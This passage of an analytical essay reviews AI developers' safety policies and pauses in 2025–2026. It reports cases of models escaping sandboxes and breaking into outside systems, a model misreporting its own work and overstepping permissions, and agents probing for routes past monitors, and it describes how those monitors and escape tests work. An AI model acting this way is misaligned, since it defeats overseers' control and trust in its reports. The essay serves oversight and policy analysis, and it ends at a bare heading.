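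Anthropic hopes that commitments of this type can help prevent an accidental race to the bottom, if other developers also prioritise safety and show that they do. This hope has some basis, because a rival that publishes a convincing safety case knows that Anthropic may then have to match it, which makes publishing less of a sacrifice. However, a conditional commitment works best after one company has shown that its models are safe. If two companies adopted the second scenario and neither had yet done so, neither would have to delay.

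### The case for the rewrite, and the replies

GovAI identifies the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0. Anthropic feared that it would pause while careless rivals continued. It accepted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the old footnote, Anthropic could have kept the rule that a model waits for adequate safeguards, and made an exception once a rival had crossed a threshold without them. The best defence of the rewrite is probably that, with several rivals close together, Anthropic would have needed the exception so often that the rule would have meant little. But to use the footnote, a company had to identify a reckless rival, acknowledge the danger and press for regulation. Under the new text, a company in the same position has no duty to delay, so it needs no exception.

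Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a further reason for wanting the company to stay near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread through competition. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

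Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is leading others into two races, one towards safer practices and the other towards superintelligence. If even the safest company's practices are woefully inadequate, as he believes, the first race doesn't justify the second. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can pull others towards better practices from second place, though less strongly. In the five-developer example, they disagree about whether the other companies would become a quarter more dangerous if Anthropic dropped back. Amodei's recruiting story is some evidence that rivals pay attention to Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much influence Anthropic would lose after a delay of a few months.

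Anthropic also justified the rewrite by arguing that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Its announcement of version 3.0 cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. According to the report, RAND's highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining its own higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the intent of the policy.

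Anthropic deserves some credit for not quietly lowering the standard while keeping the impressive wording. Still, a promise to wait for safeguards only constrains a company when the safeguards are hard to build. If the required security was impossible for one company to achieve alone, the old RSP implied a long stop, which people who took the promise seriously may have wanted.

Anthropic had also found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the test results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Anthropic had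 put the safeguards in place anyway when the evidence was unclear, but it couldn't use such evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, at a time when governments cared more about competitiveness and growth.

This explains why the thresholds failed to build a consensus, but it also creates a problem for Appendix A. To apply the first two scenarios, Anthropic has to judge whether competitors have crossed Anthropic's research threshold or soon will, and how well they contain the risk. A company that has trouble deciding whether its own models have crossed a threshold, even with full access to them, will have more trouble judging a competitor's models.

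Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the most enthusiastic defence. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says that many people who accept the changes do so with regret, but that he doesn't share this attitude. He is sad about the political environment but "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. He thinks the old policy did some things very well but had perverse effects that few people understood and that could have grown a lot as AI systems became more capable. The temptation to define higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet seems a likely example. Karnofsky doesn't believe either version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he expects a fourth version to replace this one eventually.

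His critics focused more on what people had believed about the old policy than on whether the new one was better. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* did not object to a company saying openly that it may stop adhering to its commitments if someone who doesn't adhere to them is close to building more capable models. But the commenter remembered Anthropic employees saying, at most, that Anthropic would revise the RSP as it learned what an effective one looked like.

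A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* had earlier made almost the opposite complaint. The commenter thought Anthropic had presented the RSP misleadingly, because the policy didn't strictly require the company to pause until it had sufficient safeguards, and the company was unlikely to do so in practice.

Each complaint has some support. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a reader could reasonably take it at its word. The footnote meant the promise was never quite unconditional, but the exception required a rival to have behaved recklessly first. Someone who had read the footnote and joined Anthropic because of the commitment would still not have expected a policy that imposes no duty to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards.

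### The determination of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in the paperwork for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold on which the first two scenarios depend. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. In the original prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and in an amended version it also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

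Zinner points out that this is compatible with the Mythos 5.2 system card, which had concluded a day earlier that the model did not meet the threshold. The threshold covers a doubling in the rate of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can meet it before any finished model does.

There are good reasons to allow a forecast. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that produced it is over, so a rule based on benchmarks will take effect too late. The evidence about current models was also close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models in use in July had not crossed the threshold.

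A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on some of the company's forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow. It does not appear to have said which scenario in Appendix A applies, if any, or to have revised the RSP since July.

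The wording makes it unclear whether any scenario can apply yet. A *model* is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but in November Anthropic concluded that the *company* had met the threshold, because of models it hadn't finished. The first scenario could still apply, since it includes a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The second requires Anthropic to hold its own highly capable models to its competitors' standard, but if Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable, Anthropic may not have any such models yet. Anthropic could settle this by naming the unfinished models and saying when it expected to finish them.

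The first scenario probably doesn't fit, even if one of those models is imminent. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. It would be difficult to hold that view and also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model.

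The second scenario looks even less likely. Anthropic would need strong evidence that every rival approaching the threshold could contain catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and two months later OpenAI still described rigorous safety cases for training as an aspiration. If "soon" covers a year, Anthropic would also need similar evidence about Chinese developers. So on the public evidence, Anthropic was most likely in one of the bottom two rows of the table, where the RSP does not clearly require it to delay.

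Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, which is the sort of step it had said it would strongly consider. Its plans for this threshold also include some that don't depend on competitors, such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic alignment assessments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a roadmap goal linked to another of these plans on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and judged it against the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. That work concerned the filters that stop users from getting help with biological weapons, and it does not reduce the risk that the model itself is misaligned.

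### The joint statement and Anthropic's answers

The listing also drew public criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

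Two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, also signed. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development and removed key tripwires for self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

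The charge about pausing is largely accurate, since Anthropic now promises to delay only in two narrow cases. The charge about tripwires is partly right, because the RSP still has a threshold for automated research, but crossing it no longer leads to a stop unless conditions about competitors are also met. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better describes the November determination, which appeared in an amended prospectus. The institute's own page, published eight days after that amendment, still quotes the earlier wording that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

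Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In a speech on 19 November, the day trading began, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed when training and releasing models to be confident that they would stay safe and under human control. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would not yield to commercial or political pressure. The Brazilian magazine noted that Anthropic had yet to show how this commitment would change its products. In the remarks Exame reported, Amodei didn't say which scenario applies.

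Amodei's essay at the end of the month comes closer to an answer. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". Unlike the promises in Appendix A, that statement has no exception for competitors. It also includes no test for whether AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find out in time if it can't.

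Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. He suspects Amodei would oppose it. If Amodei would support such a pause, rivals are the main obstacle, and better evidence about their safeguards should change what Anthropic does. If he would oppose it, Anthropic's decision to continue depends mostly on its argument that it can build these models safely. A model that keeps failing alignment checks weakens that argument, however careless Anthropic's competitors are.

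## What developers did when models failed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, even though a close rival gives a company a reason to keep going. Most of these stops lasted weeks, and other work usually continued. Only some followed a failed alignment check. In other cases the company had found a breach of containment or a jump in hacking ability, or it wanted better protections before it started training.

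### Early delays to releases

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model with open weights, which anyone would be able to download and run. It was the second delay in four weeks. Altman said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas of the model's behaviour, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The stated reason was a lack of evidence, not a bad test result. OpenAI had good reason to wait, because a company can't recall weights once people have copied them. It released the model in August. That spring, Anthropic had instead retrained the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot until the company was content to release the result.

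Anthropic held its Mythos model back for longer. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece critical of the company, quotes the post. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another hostile account, reports that Anthropic thought the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. According to the same piece, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Anthropic had also found alignment failures in Mythos Preview, but its stated reason for the hold was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, so the case is weak evidence of what the company does when a model misbehaves.

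### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Misbehaviour was the only reason for the stop that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its new model could pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long period, and this persistence made it a good researcher but also hard to contain. In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it devised a new technique for doing so. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

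OpenAI paused its employees' access until it had new tests, alignment work and closer monitoring in place. Its Preparedness Framework probably didn't require this, because the rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use covers only *large-scale* deployment, and OpenAI had allowed only limited use. This is the most complete case of a developer finding misconduct, halting use, correcting the model and then testing it again. The halt had to cover internal use because the failures appeared there, before any customer had the model.

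### The Hugging Face incident and the work on Astra

Later in July OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. During internal cybersecurity tests, several of its models escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff used. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the models broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

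Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The stop had no single end date, because OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly and then worked through the remaining jobs one by one. Some could resume only after further changes, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

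On 7 August, OpenAI separately paused any internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack, that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. Tests of Astra had shown large gains in coding and hacking over a few days, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

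This stop has the clearest basis in a framework of any in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, and Forlini writes that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical threshold. But the halt clause applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI therefore acted earlier than the clause literally required. Anthropic had been similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research, but had not treated that doubt as a reason to stop.

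The stop was also partial, since Astra training that met the new requirements continued. Read literally, the clause might not have required even a partial stop. It requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company designated Astra as Critical and published the safeguards together on 1 September. The duty to halt could have begun and ended that day, leaving only the requirement that the safeguards be good enough during development.

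### The August training pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning was still on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI said it was tightening safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research, though it told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

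The two parts of this stop ended under different conditions. During the two-week pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring to more of the work. For the largest run, it wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, check that its safeguards worked and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This made alignment evidence an announced condition for training, which it isn't in the Preparedness Framework.

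OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. In its announcement ten days earlier, it had not specified any test the evidence had to pass or score it had to reach. The smaller runs may well have gone better than expected, but readers had no standard for judging the restart.

OpenAI wrote that upcoming models called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and did not present the training pause as the application of a clause. Axios quotes Jakub Pachocki describing an urgent need to raise standards and to prepare for similar development at other companies. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. That may be true of training, but the company had already suspended internal use of the long-horizon model.

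The August changes also included a small stop condition for everyday use. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

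This rule places the burden of proof correctly, because an unclear result leads to a stop without the teams having to show that anything harmful has happened. It applies to all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which is a lot for its largest jobs. The rule depends on the monitors detecting the problem. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Forlini points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which such reasoning did not always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their written reasoning.

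### The September pause

In September an agent running on a research model gained limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. The model had done little damage, but it had again got past a limit two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools in tests and internal work during the pause.

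The pause lasted 11 days. To decide whether to end it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, quoting the company, that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

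In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would catch. This standard is defensible for a company that can intervene quickly, but it is weaker than a claim that the models can't get out. The exercise also relied on AI agents to report the weaknesses they found, and an agent that wanted to keep a way out for later would have had a reason not to report it.

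On 22 October two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

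OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, people who had read about the pause in September would have had no reason to think training had resumed. If a company can end a pause privately, outsiders can't object to the restart until weeks later.

The framework did not require this pause either, since it only requires OpenAI to review safeguards that show signs of failing. OpenAI's published reasons for resuming concern the barriers around the models. They do not include a finding that the research model had become less inclined to look for a way out.

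### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up on one model because of how it behaved. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

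This is the closest real case to the invented rule about a model's false accounts of its own work. OpenAI stopped the release because the model behaved poorly in alignment tests. The company didn't need to find that the model had crossed a new capability threshold, and no accident was reported.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to be useful. A model that asks for permission at every obstacle is little help with a long task, but one trained not to give up may start ignoring limits. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". Perhaps the training that reduced the laziness also caused some of the overreach, although Jain gave no such diagnosis in the published interview. If so, that is a problem for a plan to retrain models until they pass, because each correction can spoil a previously good result.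 In August OpenAI had also said it was training its most capable models to be honest about their own actions, but that work either came too late for GPT-6.1 Astra or wasn't enough.

OpenAI's reasons for the decision are clearer than the standard it applied. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). The Preparedness Framework sets no maximum rate for dishonesty or unauthorised actions, so the bar was apparently internal. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests that OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by whether it had regressed. A model as dishonest as the previous one would pass that test.

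OpenAI cancelled the release rather than postponing it, so there is no condition for resuming. It said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It kept the base model, the network before later training shapes its behavior, for further training. That is sensible if the dishonesty came from the later training, but if it came from the base model, the next version starts with the same fault. The earlier failures would then be a reason for some suspicion even if that version passed the same tests.

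The decision looks more selective when compared with OpenAI's handling of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing that model on 3 September despite its reduced monitorability, which made it harder for overseers to tell what it was doing. A model that is hard to monitor can still be honest, but the evidence for its honesty is weaker, and in August OpenAI had named monitoring as one of the three safeguards its approach to more capable models relied on. A company that stops a release when it sees more deception, but not when it becomes less able to see deception, will tend to favour models that hide their faults, even if nobody at the company intends this. A rule that treated a large loss of monitorability as a failed check would prevent this bias.

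### Anthropic's August pause

After a review of 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during evaluations. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic still said that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

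On 31 August Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which disclosed that it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings) for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance Axios had reported 12 days earlier, even though the pause was narrower than OpenAI's and other training continued.

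If a model learns to break rules because a certain type of task rewards it, pausing the environments that contain those tasks addresses the cause, whereas suspending all training for a month and then bringing the same tasks back would not. A finding of this kind triggers neither of the duties to delay in Anthropic's current RSP, so the company was again acting on its own judgement.

### The delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run

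On 30 November, Anthropic announced both a pause in model releases and a delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* opens with the pause, while WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers the delay. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The pause concerns what customers might do with the models, so the training delay bears more directly on alignment.

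StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage on training from Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did this "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and not because of any safety or security incident or credible concern about one.

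So no model had failed a check, and the delayed model didn't yet exist to be tested. Waiting at this stage can still help with alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments, and that before adopting a major change to its algorithms, it now assesses whether the change would make models harder to monitor. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. If these changes work, they may prevent failures that engineers would otherwise have to train out of a finished model.

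Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It hasn't named a test for whether progress is sufficient, and the passage on the delay doesn't cite a clause of the RSP. The eventual decision may still be documented, since Freedom Bunker lists a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, signed off by the Responsible Scaling Officer, as one of Anthropic's recent steps.

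Anthropic also introduced a shorter, recurring wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. The wait applies even if the model has passed every check, so staff get time to look for problems without first having to argue that something is wrong. But because the wait has a fixed length, it can end without the model having passed any checks.

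Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which told investors that it had postponed a pre-training run "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights against theft.

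The prospectus helps to answer the first doubt, because a false statement there carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something moved. But it also raises the question of how much of the delay was for alignment. Tech Trenches' summary of the prospectus mentions only the security of the weights, whereas five weeks later Amodei presented alignment as equally important. Both motives could have been present throughout, but it would be a mistake to count all six weeks as time spent on alignment.

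How much ground Anthropic lost is also uncertain. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, said that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks to OpenAI. Investors didn't seem to mind either, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a major index had to buy them that day.

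### Limits of self-reported stops

The table lists the stops in rough order of date.

| Stop | What the company found | What it halted | How long, and what ended it | Basis in its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, open-weight model, 2025 | Not enough evidence on high-risk areas | Release | Until August 2025, after more tests | None apparent |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Strong ability to exploit software flaws | General release | February to June; public release of a model of the same class | None apparent |
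| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Attempts to act outside its sandbox | Internal access | Until new tests, alignment work and monitoring were in place | Beyond what the text required |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Models broke into outside systems | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research | Varied by job; each had to meet new controls | None apparent |
| OpenAI, Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Internal work below the new security standard | From 7 August; each job had to meet the standard | Preparedness Framework |
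| OpenAI, release-bound models | The incident, Astra and rapid progress | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; stronger environments and monitoring | Went beyond the framework |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Start of the run | Until 28 August; smaller runs, safeguard checks and alignment evidence | Went beyond the framework |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models broke into outside systems | Higher-risk training environments, external cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments | None apparent |
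| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days; repairs, network limits, better monitoring | Beyond what the text required |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action | Release | Permanent | Internal bar |
| Anthropic, next model | Standards too low for the next generation | Pre-training | At least six weeks; Anthropic must be satisfied | "Would strongly consider" |
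| Anthropic, newer models | Misuse detection not good enough | General release | Until detection improves | None apparent |

These cases are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop training. OpenAI suspended some of its most valuable training twice within about two months and restarted both times, at what it called "great cost". A company that has done this can't easily argue that its systems or investors make a pause of a few weeks impossible. The cases don't show that a company could pause for a year, because it would then lose its position rather than just part of its lead.

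Announced stops are poor evidence of how often developers stop when they should. Suppose one company's models fail a serious alignment check five times in a year, and it halts work each time. Another company's models fail 50 times, and it halts work five times. If both companies announce only their stops, each will report five, and they will look equally responsible. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know about the 45 failures after which the second company kept working.

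Developers don't always volunteer their failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. KTVU mentions no halt at either company, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Companies also choose when to publicise the stops that reflect well on them. Amodei publicly defended the Mythos hold about four months after it ended, and the training delay appeared first in a list of risks for investors and later in an essay about responsibility.

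A company may also have had other reasons to wait. In his reply to Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it has no real choice, for reasons that aren't obvious from outside. A shortage of chips or a disappointing model could also delay a launch. This is less of a worry for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had a launch planned within weeks and named two specific faults, than for a training run whose original schedule nobody outside the company saw.

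Most of the stops also ended when the developer repaired the sandboxes, cut off the models' internet access or added monitors. Those were the right first steps for models that had been breaking into other companies' systems, but they did not show whether the models had become any less inclined to try. Only the long-horizon model and the largest training run had to wait for alignment work or evidence of alignment, and in both cases OpenAI decided when it had enough.

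None of these accounts gives the number of times a developer retrained a model before clearing it or giving up. The *Journal*'s report on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't include how many attempts came before the version that OpenAI rejected. The evaluators now working inside both companies could report the number if they get the records of earlier versions and permission to publish it.

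## The charge that the commitments are too vague to enforce

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, outsiders couldn't check whether it had enough evidence of alignment, because it had never published how much was enough. Critics think most commitments in frontier safety frameworks have this weakness. They usually combine four complaints. A framework may not define the standard a model must meet, or how sure the developer must be that the model meets it. It may also let the developer judge the result and rewrite the rule afterwards. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a company could fix one and leave the other three.

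### Undefined standards and levels of assurance

OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is the best-known undefined standard. Suppose a model sometimes tries to switch off its own monitoring, and other safeguards stop 95% of its attempts. Without violating the framework, one safety panel could call that sufficient because engineers can usually repair the damage from the other 5%, while another could call it insufficient because the model needs to succeed only once. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase would fit any level of danger equally well. He also couldn't tell whether OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons concerned a model that could help 0.01% of novices or all of them.

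OpenAI presented its April 2025 update as setting "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The claim has some merit, because the framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level of efficacy it must reach. This gives the panel more to judge by than the phrase alone. But OpenAI chooses those levels for each deployment and doesn't list them among the things it promises to publish. Anthropic's "strong argument" standard also isn't tied to a fixed, public level, and it doesn't require the company to set one at all.

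A precise standard can still leave open how certain the developer must be. One claim OpenAI accepts as support for a model's safety is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors". Two companies could both read this as fewer than one lie in 1,000 tasks, and both could find that their models tell no lies in 500 tests. The first might release its model because its best estimate of the rate is zero. The second might wait, because a model that lies once in 200 tasks, five times the limit, would still have about an 8% chance of telling no lies in 500 tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, it would need about 3,000 tests without a lie. OpenAI's wording permits both decisions, even though the companies agree on the standard and the evidence.

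### Self-assessment and freedom to rewrite

OpenAI will work with outside evaluators on a model's dangerous capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing. Under that wording, after three failed alignment checks, the company could invite METR to test the fourth version or decide that its own tests were enough. OpenAI's 2023 framework had promised independent audits. Stein-Perlman calls the new wording weaker but more honest, because in his view OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

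Google's framework leaves a similar decision to Google, which promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google about new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and found the update safe to launch. This is the Midas Project's own account, but given the scores, it is hard to see what increase would count as material if this one didn't.

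The fourth complaint would remain even if an outsider judged every result. OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability. It could use such an update to define the safeguards a Critical model needs, or to raise the threshold so that the next model falls below it.

The 2025 update shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change weakens a rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", and that safety experts were split over the changes. The old limit applied to a model's score with safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could have passed it too. But OpenAI now has to find the safeguards sufficient instead of assigning each model a published grade.

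Anthropic's critics had a clearer case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an old exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the company's conditions for pausing were "very clear". After Anthropic dropped them, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. The distinction is coherent, but it also supports the critics' point that the lines could move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

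### What the studies of the texts measured

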